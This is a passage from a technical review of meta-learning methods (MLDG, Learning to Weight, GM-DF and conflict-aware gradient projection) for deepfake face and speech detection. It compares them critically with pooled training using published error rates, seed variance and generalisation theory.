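Generators can share a shortcut as well as a useful trace. The four generators in FaceForensics++ all alter faces in real videos, and a blending seam can make their gradients agree. MLDG would then strengthen a cue that wholly synthetic faces lack. If the gradients instead point in opposite directions, the combined step can undo progress on one part. Several recent speech methods try to remove this conflict.

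### Learning to Weight

In 2021, Sun, Liu and colleagues, in *Domain General Face Forgery Detection by Learning to Weight*, applied the idea to fake faces. Their method, Learning to Weight (LTW), adds a small network that decides how much each training image counts. From the detector's features for image $i$, this network computes a weight $p_i$ between 0 and 1. With $K$ images in a batch and a loss $\ell_i$ for each, the training loss is

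$$T(\theta) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i\,\ell_i(\theta).$$

LTW puts half of the generators in the training part and the rest in the check part. For each fake in a training batch, it draws the corresponding real face for the check batch, and for each real face a corresponding fake. It then takes the temporary step on the weighted loss. Since that step depends on the image weights, the check loss $M$ shows how each of them should change:

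$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial p_i} = -\frac{\alpha}{K}\,\nabla M(\theta')^\top\nabla\ell_i(\theta).$$

An image gains weight when its gradient points in a similar direction to the check gradient. This is the dot product from the Taylor argument, applied to single images. In the examples Sun, Liu and colleagues show, failed face swaps and blurred or badly lit faces get low weights, while clear, convincing fakes get high ones.

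A further loss pulls the outputs for real faces towards a common centre and pushes those for fakes away from it. The reasoning is that real faces vary less than fakes from many different generators. The stated objective, $T(\theta) + \beta M(\theta')$, is a better basis for implementation than the printed update rule, which adds $\beta$ times the temporary weights themselves. With the recommended $\beta = 1$, that would roughly double every weight at each step.

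Sun, Liu and colleagues trained on all four generators in FaceForensics++ and tested on Celeb-DF and DFDC. The table gives accuracy and AUC in per cent. The last two columns are averages over the four training generators.

| Method | Celeb-DF: accuracy | Celeb-DF: AUC | DFDC: accuracy | DFDC: AUC | Known generators: accuracy | Known generators: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deepfake training | 59.0 | 50.1 | 51.4 | 52.5 | 50.9 | 51.3 |
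| Pooled training | 60.9 | 62.4 | 61.5 | 68.5 | 91.4 | 98.1 |
| MLDG | 59.5 | 60.9 | 60.7 | 68.2 | 91.8 | 97.8 |
| LTW | 63.4 | 64.1 | 63.1 | 69.0 | 93.8 | 98.5 |

LTW's accuracy of about 63% on unseen fakes is modest. On Celeb-DF, a network never trained on deepfakes was 59.0% accurate even though it ranked items no better than chance. LTW beat pooled training by 1.6 to 2.5 points in accuracy and by 0.5 to 1.7 points in AUC. MLDG did slightly worse than pooled training on both new datasets.

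They also left out one FaceForensics++ generator at a time. These are the results on high-quality video, in per cent:

| Generator left out | Pooled: accuracy | MLDG: accuracy | LTW: accuracy | Pooled: AUC | MLDG: AUC | LTW: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 82.4 | 84.2 | 85.6 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.7 |
| Face2Face | 63.3 | 63.4 | 65.6 | 80.1 | 77.1 | 80.2 |
| FaceSwap | 50.0 | 52.7 | 54.9 | 54.3 | 60.9 | 64.0 |
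| NeuralTextures | 60.8 | 62.1 | 65.3 | 77.4 | 78.0 | 77.3 |
| Average | 64.1 | 65.6 | 67.9 | 75.7 | 77.0 | 78.6 |

LTW's advantage in AUC comes mostly from FaceSwap. On Face2Face and NeuralTextures, it was more accurate than pooled training with about the same AUC, so its threshold fitted better but it ranked images no better.

Each part of LTW contributed a little. With Deepfakes left out of training, removing the extra loss, the image weights or the check step lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 1.9 points. But Sun, Liu and colleagues compared settings such as $\beta$ on the same left-out generator, so LTW benefited somewhat from target data. They also trained every method without data augmentation, which they acknowledge greatly affects generalisation. Pooled training with augmentation might have matched LTW. LTW's advantage was also smaller with a larger network. With EfficientNet-B4, LTW raised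 average accuracy across all the test sets only from 82.3% to 83.0%, and AUC fell from 87.4% to 87.3%.

### GM-DF

In *GM-DF*, Lai, Yu and colleagues (2024) treated each dataset as a domain because they had found that adding a dataset to pooled training could make a detector worse on other datasets. The table shows AUC in per cent on two datasets absent from training. UCF and RECCE are earlier face detectors, and the third training dataset, DFF, contains faces made or altered with Stable Diffusion and a face-swapping tool.

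| Detector | DFDC: FaceForensics++ only | DFDC: with Celeb-DF | DFDC: with Celeb-DF and DFF | WildDeepfake: FaceForensics++ only | WildDeepfake: with Celeb-DF | WildDeepfake: with Celeb-DF and DFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 75.5 | 67.2 | 58.8 | 62.7 | 59.3 | 58.8 |
| CLIP | 76.0 | 67.4 | 55.4 | 74.3 | 65.8 | 73.5 |
| UCF | 80.5 | 65.4 | 67.4 | 73.4 | 67.5 | 72.1 |
| RECCE | 75.2 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 77.9 | 64.6 | 66.0 |
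| GM-DF | – | – | 77.5 | – | – | 79.7 |

GM-DF starts from a CLIP encoder and adds a small expert module for each training dataset. For input $x$, a layer computes

$$F_\theta(x) + \Delta F^{\,n}_\theta(x),$$

where $F_\theta$ is common to all datasets and $\Delta F^{\,n}_\theta$ is the correction from expert $n$. An attention layer combines the experts' outputs, so the operator doesn't need to know where a file came from. The network also learns to reconstruct hidden patches of each face, which is meant to preserve fine detail.

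Each GM-DF training step holds back one dataset. The experts and a set of learned prompts train on the remaining datasets, and the shared encoder then trains on the one held back. MLDG discards its inner update, but GM-DF seems to keep the experts' updates, which makes it closer to training two sets of weights in alternation.

While the shared encoder trains, an alignment loss brings the features of the two parts together. If $\mu_s$ and $\mu_t$ are their means and $\Sigma_s$ and $\Sigma_t$ their covariances, the loss is

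$$\lVert\mu_s-\mu_t\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_s+\Sigma_t-2(\Sigma_s\Sigma_t)^{1/2}\big).$$

For a single feature, this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. As with alignment to an unlabelled target, a difference in the share of fakes can pull real items towards fakes. Here the labels are available, so balanced batches can prevent this.

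GM-DF clearly beat the other detectors trained on the same three datasets, but UCF trained on FaceForensics++ alone did better on DFDC, at 80.5%. In a separate test, GM-DF trained only on FaceForensics++ reached 77.2% on DFDC, so the two additional datasets may have improved its DFDC result very little. Xception's score also differs between the two tests, so they don't match exactly. GM-DF seems to have avoided the harm from mixing datasets more than it benefited from the extra data. Across four combinations of three training datasets, its lead in AUC over the best competitor ranged from 0.3 to 3.2 points.

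It is unclear how much each part contributes. On WildDeepfake, the AUC was 73.5% for the CLIP baseline, 74.4% with the alignment loss and 77.2% with the experts and their two-stage training. Combining the alignment loss with the experts gave only 75.1%, but adding reconstruction to both gave 79.7%. Lai and colleagues did not test the experts and reconstruction without alignment, so the alignment loss may not have helped the final detector. They also did not train the experts without meta-learning, so the results don't show how much it added.

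### What followed

*Controllable Guide-Space for Generalizable Face Forgery Detection* (2023) gives each kind of forgery its own region of the feature space, whereas the earlier LTW treated all fakes as one class. It reports AUCs of 85.0% on Celeb-DF and 81.7% on DFDC, far above LTW's original 64.1% and 69.0%. But scores depend heavily on test conditions, and Lai and colleagues list LTW at 77.1% and 74.6% on the same two datasets.

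Better encoders brought large gains without meta-learning. When one FaceForensics++ generator is left out of training at a time, *UniForensics* (2024), which uses a general face encoder, reports an average AUC of 98.8%, compared with 78.6% for LTW. Good detectors are now hard to tell apart on this test. Peng and colleagues tested on 17 unseen methods instead of one.

In *Difficulty-Aware Meta-Learning for Cross-Domain Face Forgery Detection*, Jin and Tan (2025) weight whole training tasks by difficulty, much as LTW weights images, but their detector then adapts to a few samples from the target. Jia and colleagues argued that the fixed update rules in earlier meta-learning methods cause forgetting, and used a partly learned rule instead.

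The problem with mixing datasets that motivated GM-DF also occurs with wholly generated images. *Scaling Up AI-Generated Image Detection with Generator-Aware Prototypes* reports that adding generators to pooled training helps at first, but that performance then stagnates and eventually falls. The paper attributes this to growing overlap between the features of real and generated images, and to frozen encoders that cannot adapt to the greater variety. To address this, it uses a small set of learned forgery prototypes and LoRA.

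### Choosing the domains and the split

The choice of domains determines which kind of change MLDG simulates. Making each generator a domain puts new kinds of fakes in the check part, while making each dataset a domain also adds new real material. *DGS-MLDG* (Qin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combined three speech datasets but made each of their 22 generators a separate domain. Qin, Lee and Tu had only six generators and made a noisy copy of each, giving 12 domains. They reused the same real recordings in every domain, so the check part never included real speech from a new source, although such speech is a major cause of errors on In-the-Wild.

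Two generators may also be too similar for the check to be useful. An operator can find out by training a detector on each generator and testing it on all the others. *Conflict-Aware Meta-Learning for Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection* did this with 14 speech generators. Accuracy was often high when the training and test generators both came from ASVspoof 5, but fell as low as 40.4% when they came from different datasets.

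*Sequential Learning for Domain Generalization* (2020) describes MLDG as holding out one randomly chosen domain for the check, which is also the usual choice in face anti-spoofing, the detection of photographs and masks held up to a camera. LTW's half-and-half split leaves less training data for each temporary step but checks the result on more generators. *Learning Unknown Spoof Prompts for Generalized Face Anti-Spoofing* (2025) warns that learning only what domains share can make it harder to separate real from fake within a single domain.

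If 12 domains consist of six generators and their noisy copies, a random split into halves has a 55% chance of putting a given check domain's counterpart in the training part. When that happens, the check mainly tests robustness to noise. Keeping both versions of each generator on the same side of the split avoids this.

### Step sizes, memory and time

| Study | Domains | Inner step | Check weight | Outer learning rate |
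|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Yang and colleagues | Picture styles | 0.0005 | 1 | 0.0005 |
| Sun, Liu and colleagues | Face generators | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 |
| *DGS-MLDG* | Speech generators | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.000001 |
| Qin, Lee and Tu | Speech generators with and without noise | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.000001 |

In the speech studies, the inner step size is 1,000 to 10,000 times the outer learning rate, but the two are not directly comparable because the outer update uses Adam, an optimiser that rescales gradients so that a weight typically moves by about the learning rate. The inner update multiplies the raw gradient by the step size. If a weight's gradient is 0.001, an inner step size of 0.001 moves it by one millionth, about as far as Adam typically would with a learning rate 1,000 times smaller.

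*Conflict-Aware Meta-Learning* compared inner step sizes of 0.01, 0.005 and 0.001, and check weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.5. The smallest value gave the lowest validation loss in both comparisons, so even smaller values might have done better. Reducing either setting makes MLDG more like pooled training. MLDG becomes a weighted sum of ordinary losses when the inner step is zero, and if the check weight is zero, it trains on different domains at each step and covers all of them over time. An operator can choose these settings without target data by holding one known generator out of both parts and using it for validation.

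First-order MLDG computes two gradients per step, while pooled training computes one. The total computation is similar if the two parts together contain as many items as a pooled batch, but roughly doubles if each part is a full-sized batch. MLDG also needs memory for the temporary weights and the stored training gradient. For a speech encoder with 300 million parameters, each extra copy takes about 1.2 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. *Conflict-Aware Meta-Learning* reduced the batch from 20 recordings in pooled training to 14 or 12 in meta-learning to fit within the memory of its graphics cards.

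The algorithm in *DGS-MLDG* saves memory by processing one domain at a time and adding up the gradients. LoRA saves more memory because only the small correction needs a temporary copy. In Laakkonen and colleagues' speech detector, the rank-4 corrections occupy about 3 megabytes.

Neither MLDG nor LTW slows the finished detector, because neither changes its architecture. GM-DF still needs its expert modules in use, but *GM-DF* (2025), the conference version, describes the overhead beyond standard CLIP as minimal.

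## Does meta-learning beat ordinary training?

Plain MLDG (meta-learning for domain generalisation) has not reliably beaten pooled training when both use the same network and data. A corrected version did better on speech in November 2026, but that evidence comes from one team, which did not repeat its runs with different random seeds.

### Why pooled training is hard to beat

By 2020, researchers had published more than thirty methods for domain generalisation, but had tested them with different networks, datasets and tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, tested pooled training, MLDG and seven other methods under the same conditions. They used seven image-recognition datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs and cartoons, and held out one domain at a time. On each dataset, every method got the same type of network, the same data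 augmentation and 20 attempts at finding good settings. They repeated the study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

The table shows average accuracy on the hidden domains for three ways of choosing among the 20 attempts. CORAL and MMD make features from different domains statistically similar.

| Data used to choose the settings | Pooled training (%) | MLDG (%) | Best method (%) |
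|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out items from the training domains | 67.0 | 66.8 | 67.2 (CORAL) |
| Each training domain, left out in turn | 63.8 | 64.2 | 64.7 (MMD) |
| Labelled items from the hidden domain | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.4 (MMD) |

No method beat pooled training by more than one point on average. On the four picture styles that Li, Yang and colleagues had used to introduce MLDG, pooled training reached 85.7% and MLDG 84.8%. In the original experiments, pooled training had reached 67.2% and MLDG 70.0%. A larger network, augmentation and careful tuning probably explain why pooled training improved by 18.5 points, far more than MLDG's original lead of 2.8 points.

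Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz left open whether some method could do better than pooled training. *Domain Generalisation via Risk Distribution Matching* (2023) later reported an average gain of 1.5% over pooled training on five of these benchmarks, by making the distribution of losses similar across domains. That gain is still small, and the method is not meta-learning.

Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, offered a theoretical explanation. Suppose there are $n$ training domains with $m$ examples each. They proved a limit on how much worse pooled training can do on new domains than the best classifier the network could represent. For typical classifiers, this limit shrinks at the rate

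$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{mn}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

More fakes from the same generators reduce only the $1/\sqrt{mn}$ term. They argued that anyone who claims a method beats pooled training should prove either that its error bound shrinks faster or that its classifiers can handle new domains without more data. The second proof would need assumptions about how the domains are related.

The theorem does not guarantee that pooled training works well on new generators. The full limit includes the term

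$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where the guarantee holds with a probability of at least $1-2\delta$. For a 90% guarantee with six generators, this term alone is about 1.11. Since an error rate cannot exceed 1, the theorem says nothing useful in that case. With 22 generators, the term falls to 0.58, which is still far too high to be of practical use. The proof also assumes that domains are independent random draws from one fixed distribution, whereas new generators build on earlier ones and sometimes use a new technology.

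Li, Gouk and Hospedales advise keeping pooled training but restricting the classifier more than one would for familiar data. LoRA and a frozen encoder are two ways to do this. Li and colleagues recommend choosing the strength of the restriction by leaving out one training domain at a time. In the DomainBed experiments by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, however, this method gave lower accuracy than choosing settings with held-out items from the training domains, so the best procedure remains unsettled.

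### What generator labels add

Pooled training doesn't take into account which generator made each fake, so it can select a poor classifier. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) gives an example with two classifiers. One is wrong on 30% of items in every domain, while the other makes no mistakes in half of the domains but is wrong on 50% of items in the rest. Pooled training selects the second because its average error is lower, at 25%. A deepfake detector selected this way could do no better than chance on half of the generators.

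Laakkonen, Kukanov and Hautamäki (2025), in *Generalizable speech deepfake detection via meta-learned LoRA*, accept that pooled training is hard to beat in general. They argue that deepfake detection is a special case because the two classes stay the same and each fake in the training data is labelled with the generator that made it. MLDG can use those labels to simulate the arrival of a new generator.

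MLDG also averages losses over domains, so it would not necessarily avoid the uneven classifier. It adds a preference for updates that help several generators at once.

Detectors can also use the labels in simpler ways. *Teffic-Audio* trains a speech detector on many sources with varied augmentation, and balances how often it samples each source and generator. The detector's EER was 1.454% on the combined scores from 14 test sets, the lowest of any public system on the same leaderboard. *Leveraging Gradient Reversal Loss and Multitask Learning for Datasets-Aware Audio Deepfake Detection* uses only the name of the dataset each recording came from. Training the detector to identify the dataset as an extra task reduced the average EER by 13.1% relative to the baseline. Penalising the detector for using features that reveal the dataset, instead of training it to identify the dataset, reduced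 the EER on the combined scores by 5.3%. None of these results is a direct comparison with MLDG, but they show that labels can help without meta-learning.

### MLDG with LoRA on six speech generators

Laakkonen and colleagues compared MLDG, a meta-learning method, with ordinary training on the same network. As in their work on mixtures of LoRA corrections, they froze the wav2vec 2.0 encoder and trained only the corrections and a small classifier, AASIST. All training data came from ASVspoof 2019 LA. For MLDG, they treated each of the dataset's six generators as a domain and gave it its own share of the real recordings.

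They tested the detectors on six collections. The table shows average EERs in per cent, with and without ASVspoof 5. The averages without it are calculated from the published scores.

| LoRA rank | Pooled: all six | MLDG: all six | Pooled: without ASVspoof 5 | MLDG: without ASVspoof 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.50 | 7.29 | 8.21 | 5.54 |
| 4 | 10.18 | 5.54 | 7.03 | 3.97 |
| 8 | 8.22 | 6.25 | 5.51 | 4.41 |
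| 16 | 8.29 | 7.74 | 5.87 | 6.01 |

At rank 4, MLDG's average EER was almost half that of ordinary training. Nearly half of that improvement came from ASVspoof 5, where the EER fell from 25.97% to 13.39%. On ASVspoof 2021 DF, the two methods were almost equal, at 4.37% and 4.33%. At rank 16, MLDG had no advantage outside ASVspoof 5.

The gap is also widest at rank 4. It falls from 4.6 points to 2.7 if each method uses its own best rank. Even that comparison is somewhat optimistic, because it chooses the ranks by their test results.

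### How much depends on the seed

The table contains one run per setting. Laakkonen and colleagues repeated only pooled training at rank 8, using five seeds and the five collections other than ASVspoof 5. The average EERs were 3.65%, 4.17%, 4.47%, 6.65% and 8.29%. On FakeAVCeleb, the EERs ranged from 1.24% to 11.16%. The single MLDG run at rank 8 averaged 4.41%, so two of the five pooled runs had lower average EERs and a third was within 0.1 percentage points.

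The standard deviation of the pooled averages is 1.95 points. If MLDG varies as much, the difference between one run of each method has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{2}\times 1.95 \approx 2.8 \text{ points}.$$

Without ASVspoof 5, the gap at rank 4 is 3.1 points, so chance could plausibly explain it. Averaged over all four ranks, the gap is 1.7 points with a standard error of about 1.4, which is weak evidence in favour of MLDG.

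MLDG's lead on ASVspoof 5 is also less certain than it looks. At rank 8, the original pooled run had an EER of 21.05%, compared with 15.82% for MLDG. The same three researchers later ran pooled training at rank 8 with five seeds, in their work on mixtures of LoRA corrections, and got an average EER of 16.17% on ASVspoof 5. Using that average reduces MLDG's lead from 5.2 percentage points to 0.4.

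The later version of *Generalizable speech deepfake detection via meta-learned LoRA*, presented at the signal-processing conference ICASSP in 2026, reports an average EER of 5.30% for the best MLDG detector and 8.84% for full fine-tuning. MLDG did better on five of the six collections. But the MLDG detector also used LoRA, training about 3.6 million parameters, while full fine-tuning trained 318 million, so the difference could come from LoRA, MLDG or both.

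The figure of 3.6 million corresponds to rank 16, which gave the worst of the four MLDG results in the first version. Either the settings changed or chance strongly affected the original order of the ranks.

### What MLDG changes inside the adapters

If MLDG works differently from pooled training, it should produce a different LoRA correction. Kukanov and colleagues looked for such a difference in July 2026. They took five pooled and five MLDG detectors from the ICASSP work, all at rank 16 and paired by seed, and measured how widely the important changes were spread within each correction.

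A parameter counts as important if training moved it far and the loss is sensitive to it. For parameter $p$, let $\Delta\phi_p$ be the distance it moved and $F_p$ the average squared gradient, the same measure of sensitivity that elastic weight consolidation uses. Its share of the total importance is

$$\pi_p = \frac{F_p\,\Delta\phi_p^2}{\sum_q F_q\,\Delta\phi_q^2}.$$

The effective rank, which is a different quantity from the LoRA rank, is then

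$$\exp\Big(-\sum_p \pi_p\log\pi_p\Big).$$

If four parameters are equally important, the effective rank is 4. If one has 97% of the importance and the other three have 1% each, it is about 1.2.

In an attention layer, the query and key matrices determine which moments in a recording influence one another. The value and output matrices determine what information passes between them. Each rank-16 correction has 32,768 parameters, and these are the average effective ranks:

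| Matrix | Pooled training | MLDG | Change (%) | Seeds with this direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 3,174 | 2,559 | −19.4 | 5 of 5 |
| Key | 2,912 | 2,350 | −19.3 | 5 of 5 |
| Value | 3,768 | 4,015 | +6.6 | 3 of 5 |
| Output | 3,787 | 4,901 | +29.4 | 5 of 5 |

MLDG concentrated the important changes to the query and key matrices in fewer parameters, especially in the upper 12 of the encoder's 24 layers, where the effective rank fell by 33.0% and 30.8% respectively. It spread the important changes to the output matrix across more parameters, mostly in the lower 12 layers. The overall average hardly differed between the two methods.

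Measured by distance alone, without the sensitivity weights, MLDG's changes were instead more widely spread in all four matrices. Kukanov and colleagues also multiplied together the two thin matrices of each correction and measured how many directions the product used. The query and key corrections again became more concentrated and the output corrections more spread out, so the pattern doesn't depend on how LoRA splits a correction into two matrices.

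They then added small random changes to the LoRA weights and measured how much the scores varied on In-the-Wild. With changes equal to 1% of the weights' overall size, the variance was 0.56 for pooled training and 0.11 for MLDG. This suggests MLDG makes the detector more stable, but variance depends on the scale of the scores, so doubling every score would quadruple the variance without changing the EER.

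Kukanov and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that the different pattern causes better generalisation. They also give no error rates for the ten detectors, so readers cannot check whether the pairs whose pattern changed most also improved most.

### When the gradients conflict

MLDG favours updates that help both the training part and the check part, but often no such update is available. In *Conflict-Aware Meta-Learning for Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection* (November 2026), Siqing Qin and four co-authors found that the gradients of the two parts had a negative dot product in over 43% of training steps, which means that a step following one gradient tends to raise the other loss. The rate alone doesn't show that these conflicts were severe, because two unrelated gradients in a large network would also have a negative dot product about half the time.

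Their remedy, gradient projection, leaves the training gradient $F$ unchanged. If the check gradient $G$ conflicts with it, the method removes the conflicting part:

$$G_{\text{proj}} = G-\frac{G\cdot F}{\lVert F\rVert^2}\,F \qquad \text{if } G\cdot F<0.$$

Suppose $F=(1,0)$ and $G=(-1,1)$. Their dot product is −1 and the squared length of $F$ is 1, so

$$G_{\text{proj}}=(-1,1)+(1,0)=(0,1).$$

With a check weight of 0.5, plain MLDG gives a combined gradient of $F+0.5G=(0.5,0.5)$, whereas projection gives $F+0.5G_{\text{proj}}=(1,0.5)$. Detector training can also use PCGrad, a symmetric method that removes the conflicting part from both gradients. PCGrad changes $F$ to $(0.5,0.5)$ and gives a combined gradient of $(0.5,1)$.

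The table shows how a small step changes each loss, per unit of learning rate, under the simplifying assumption that both gradients come from the same point.

| Method | Combined gradient | Change in training loss | Change in check loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MLDG | (0.5, 0.5) | −0.5 | 0 |
| Projection of $G$ only | (1, 0.5) | −1 | +0.5 |
| PCGrad | (0.5, 1) | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Projecting only $G$ protects progress on the training part but not on the check part, where the loss rises in this example. PCGrad lowers both losses here, but it did worse in the 22-generator experiments, with an EER of 6.17% on In-the-Wild and 7.69% on CodecFake, compared with 5.23% and 6.76% for projecting only $G$. The effect of a single step therefore doesn't show which method will generalise better. The team argues that the training gradient carries the main signal for telling real from fake, so weakening it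 does more harm. Generators swap roles at random, so progress on each one is protected some of the time.

Gradients from small batches are noisy, which can make a conflict appear or disappear by chance. An extended version of the method therefore compares $G$ with a moving average of earlier training gradients:

$$F_{\text{avg}} \leftarrow 0.99\,F_{\text{avg}} + 0.01\,F.$$

If the noise is independent between steps and the underlying gradient stays the same, averaging reduces the variance to about 1/199 of the original. Only the conflict test and the projection use the average, while the update itself still uses the current $F$. Using the average in the update as well raised the EER on Fake-or-Real (FoR) from 4.82% to 11.22%. Another variant applies the projection separately to each of about 572 weight matrices and other parameter groups, because some parts of the network have more conflicts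 than others.

### Does the correction help?

The main experiment used recordings from the six generators in ASVspoof 2019 LA and a noisy copy of each set, which made 12 domains. The team added two classifiers, Conformer-TCM and AASIST, to the same speech encoder. The control was pooled training on the same original and noisy recordings, so augmentation alone cannot explain a difference. All figures are EERs in per cent.

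| Training method | Conformer: 2021 DF | Conformer: In-the-Wild | Conformer: FoR | AASIST: 2021 DF | AASIST: In-the-Wild | AASIST: FoR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, earlier published results | 2.06 | 7.79 | 10.69 | 3.69 | 10.46 | 7.47 |
| Pooled, with noisy copies | 2.00 | 7.34 | 5.31 | 2.61 | 7.21 | 4.90 |
| Plain MLDG | 2.19 | 6.47 | 5.91 | 2.74 | 7.33 | 5.81 |
| MLDG with projection | 1.88 | 5.96 | 5.31 | 1.79 | 6.81 | 3.54 |
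| Projection with moving average | 1.82 | 5.69 | 4.82 | 1.43 | 4.98 | 2.87 |
| The same, for each group of parameters | 1.57 | 5.92 | 4.23 | 1.73 | 5.84 | 3.41 |

Plain MLDG did worse than the control, pooled training with the noisy copies, in five of the six comparisons. With the Conformer classifier, MLDG's EER on FoR was 5.91%, against 5.31% for the control and 10.69% for the published pooled detector. Plain MLDG would look very good if it were compared only with the published detector.

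Projection with the moving average beat the control in all six comparisons. The largest relative improvement was on ASVspoof 2021 DF with AASIST, where the EER fell by 45.2%, from 2.61% to 1.43%. The absolute gains with AASIST were larger on In-the-Wild and FoR, at 2.2 and 2.0 percentage points.

The team acknowledges that these results need repeating with several seeds. Its tests of the moving average give a rough idea of how much they might vary. With the Conformer classifier, weighting the old average by 0.88 gave an EER of 4.34% on FoR, while 0.90 gave 5.39%. Such a small change in weight is unlikely to matter that much, so the difference of about a point may be chance. The Conformer detector's 0.5-point gain on FoR is smaller than that, but its gain on In-the-Wild is more convincing. The three versions with projection in the table had EERs between 5.69% and 5.96%, below the control's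 7.34%, and even the variant that also used the average in the update had 6.85%. However, all these comparisons depend on a single control run.

Better pooled training can also close much of the gap. DPDA trains on pooled data and removes conflicts that arise from augmentation. With AASIST, its published EERs are 5.42% on In-the-Wild and 3.04% on FoR. Projection with the moving average was only 0.4 and 0.2 points better, and the version that projects each group of parameters separately was worse than DPDA on both datasets.

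The evidence for projection has grown quickly. In September, Qin and colleagues reported average relative reductions in EER of 5.29% for the basic method and 4.04% for a layer-by-layer version. A 5.29% relative reduction would lower an EER of 10% only to about 9.5%. The gains in November were much larger, but the same team reported them. In four of the six November comparisons with the control, projection alone accounted for more than half of the improvement, and the moving average added the rest.

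### From six generators to 22

The team then combined ASVspoof 2019 LA, ASVspoof 5 and CFAD, a collection of Chinese speech, and treated each of their 22 generators as a domain. All detectors used a third classifier, Mamba. The table shows EERs in per cent, and its last row is the unweighted average of the eight above it.

| Test collection | Pooled training | Plain MLDG | MLDG with projection | Projection with moving average | The same, for each group of parameters |
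|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2021 DF | 0.92 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| ASVspoof 5 | 8.57 | 9.69 | 10.24 | 9.41 | 9.14 |
| CFAD, unseen test | 24.33 | 24.16 | 23.86 | 23.79 | 24.10 |
| ADD 2023, round 1 | 19.16 | 18.14 | 17.76 | 17.77 | 17.95 |
| ADD 2023, round 2 | 23.23 | 23.03 | 23.19 | 20.28 | 21.60 |
| In-the-Wild | 6.71 | 6.47 | 5.23 | 4.65 | 5.54 |
| CodecFake | 7.66 | 7.24 | 6.76 | 6.85 | 5.63 |
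| FoR | 4.92 | 4.60 | 4.55 | 4.19 | 3.97 |
| Average | 11.9 | 11.8 | 11.6 | 11.0 | 11.1 |

Plain MLDG was almost level with pooled training on average. Projection with the moving average did about one point better, with its clearest gains on In-the-Wild and the second round of ADD 2023.

On ASVspoof 5, pooled training beat every form of meta-learning. The team suggests that the changes meta-learning simulates during training help less when the test resembles the training data. The test generators in ASVspoof 5 are new, but the recordings come from the same collection as part of the training data. Meta-learning therefore did worse in a test that mainly changed the generator, and better in several that also changed the source of the recordings. This is surprising because the method treats generators as its domains. Some of its benefit may come from coping with different recordings rather than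 new generators.

All the methods had EERs of about 24% on CFAD, even though eight of the 22 training generators came from that collection. Meta-learning and pooled training performed almost equally, so an operator facing such errors would probably gain more from finding out what the test recordings have that the training data lack than from switching between the two methods.

### The 67% and 95% pilot

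The team argues from the pilot with accuracies of 67.1% and 95.0% that MLDG needs a large difference between its training and check parts. The more accurate detector had an advantage, because it had already trained on three of the six generators in its test and on real speech from the same studio recordings.

Pooled training on that detector's data would show how much of the 28-point gap came from this advantage. If pooled training also reached about 95%, the pilot would not support simulating a large change. Testing both detectors on a third collection, such as In-the-Wild, could also separate the two explanations.

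### Images and video

The evidence for images and video is older and mixed. In the 2021 Learning to Weight experiments, plain MLDG did slightly worse than pooled training on Celeb-DF and DFDC. It led by 1.3 points in average AUC on left-out FaceForensics++ generators, but that lead came entirely from FaceSwap, and it was about 0.6 points behind on the other three. Those experiments used no augmentation, and in the speech experiments augmentation alone removed most of plain MLDG's apparent advantage. The GM-DF experiments did not separate the effect of meta-learning from that of the expert modules.

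Laakkonen and colleagues left visual deepfakes to future work. Meta-learning is common in the related field of face anti-spoofing. *Learning Unknown Spoof Prompts for Generalized Face Anti-Spoofing* describes recent methods that train an expert for each domain and combine them through meta-learning. Success there may not carry over to deepfakes, because a printed photograph or a mask leaves different traces than a generator does.

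Meta-learning can also restrict what an operator can use. *Generalize Your Face Forgery Detectors* (2024) discusses OST, a method that updates a face detector for each test image. OST requires meta-training the detector first, so an operator cannot simply add it to a detector that someone else trained in the ordinary way.

GenD would be a good basis for a fair test, because it already does well with pooled training and trains so few parameters that MLDG would need little extra memory. Researchers could train it with pooled training and with MLDG on the same paired videos, using the same augmentation and at least five seeds. The training data would need several generators of wholly synthetic faces in addition to the four generators in FaceForensics++, which all alter faces in existing videos. Some runs would have to hold out all the wholly synthetic faces, and others the face swaps.
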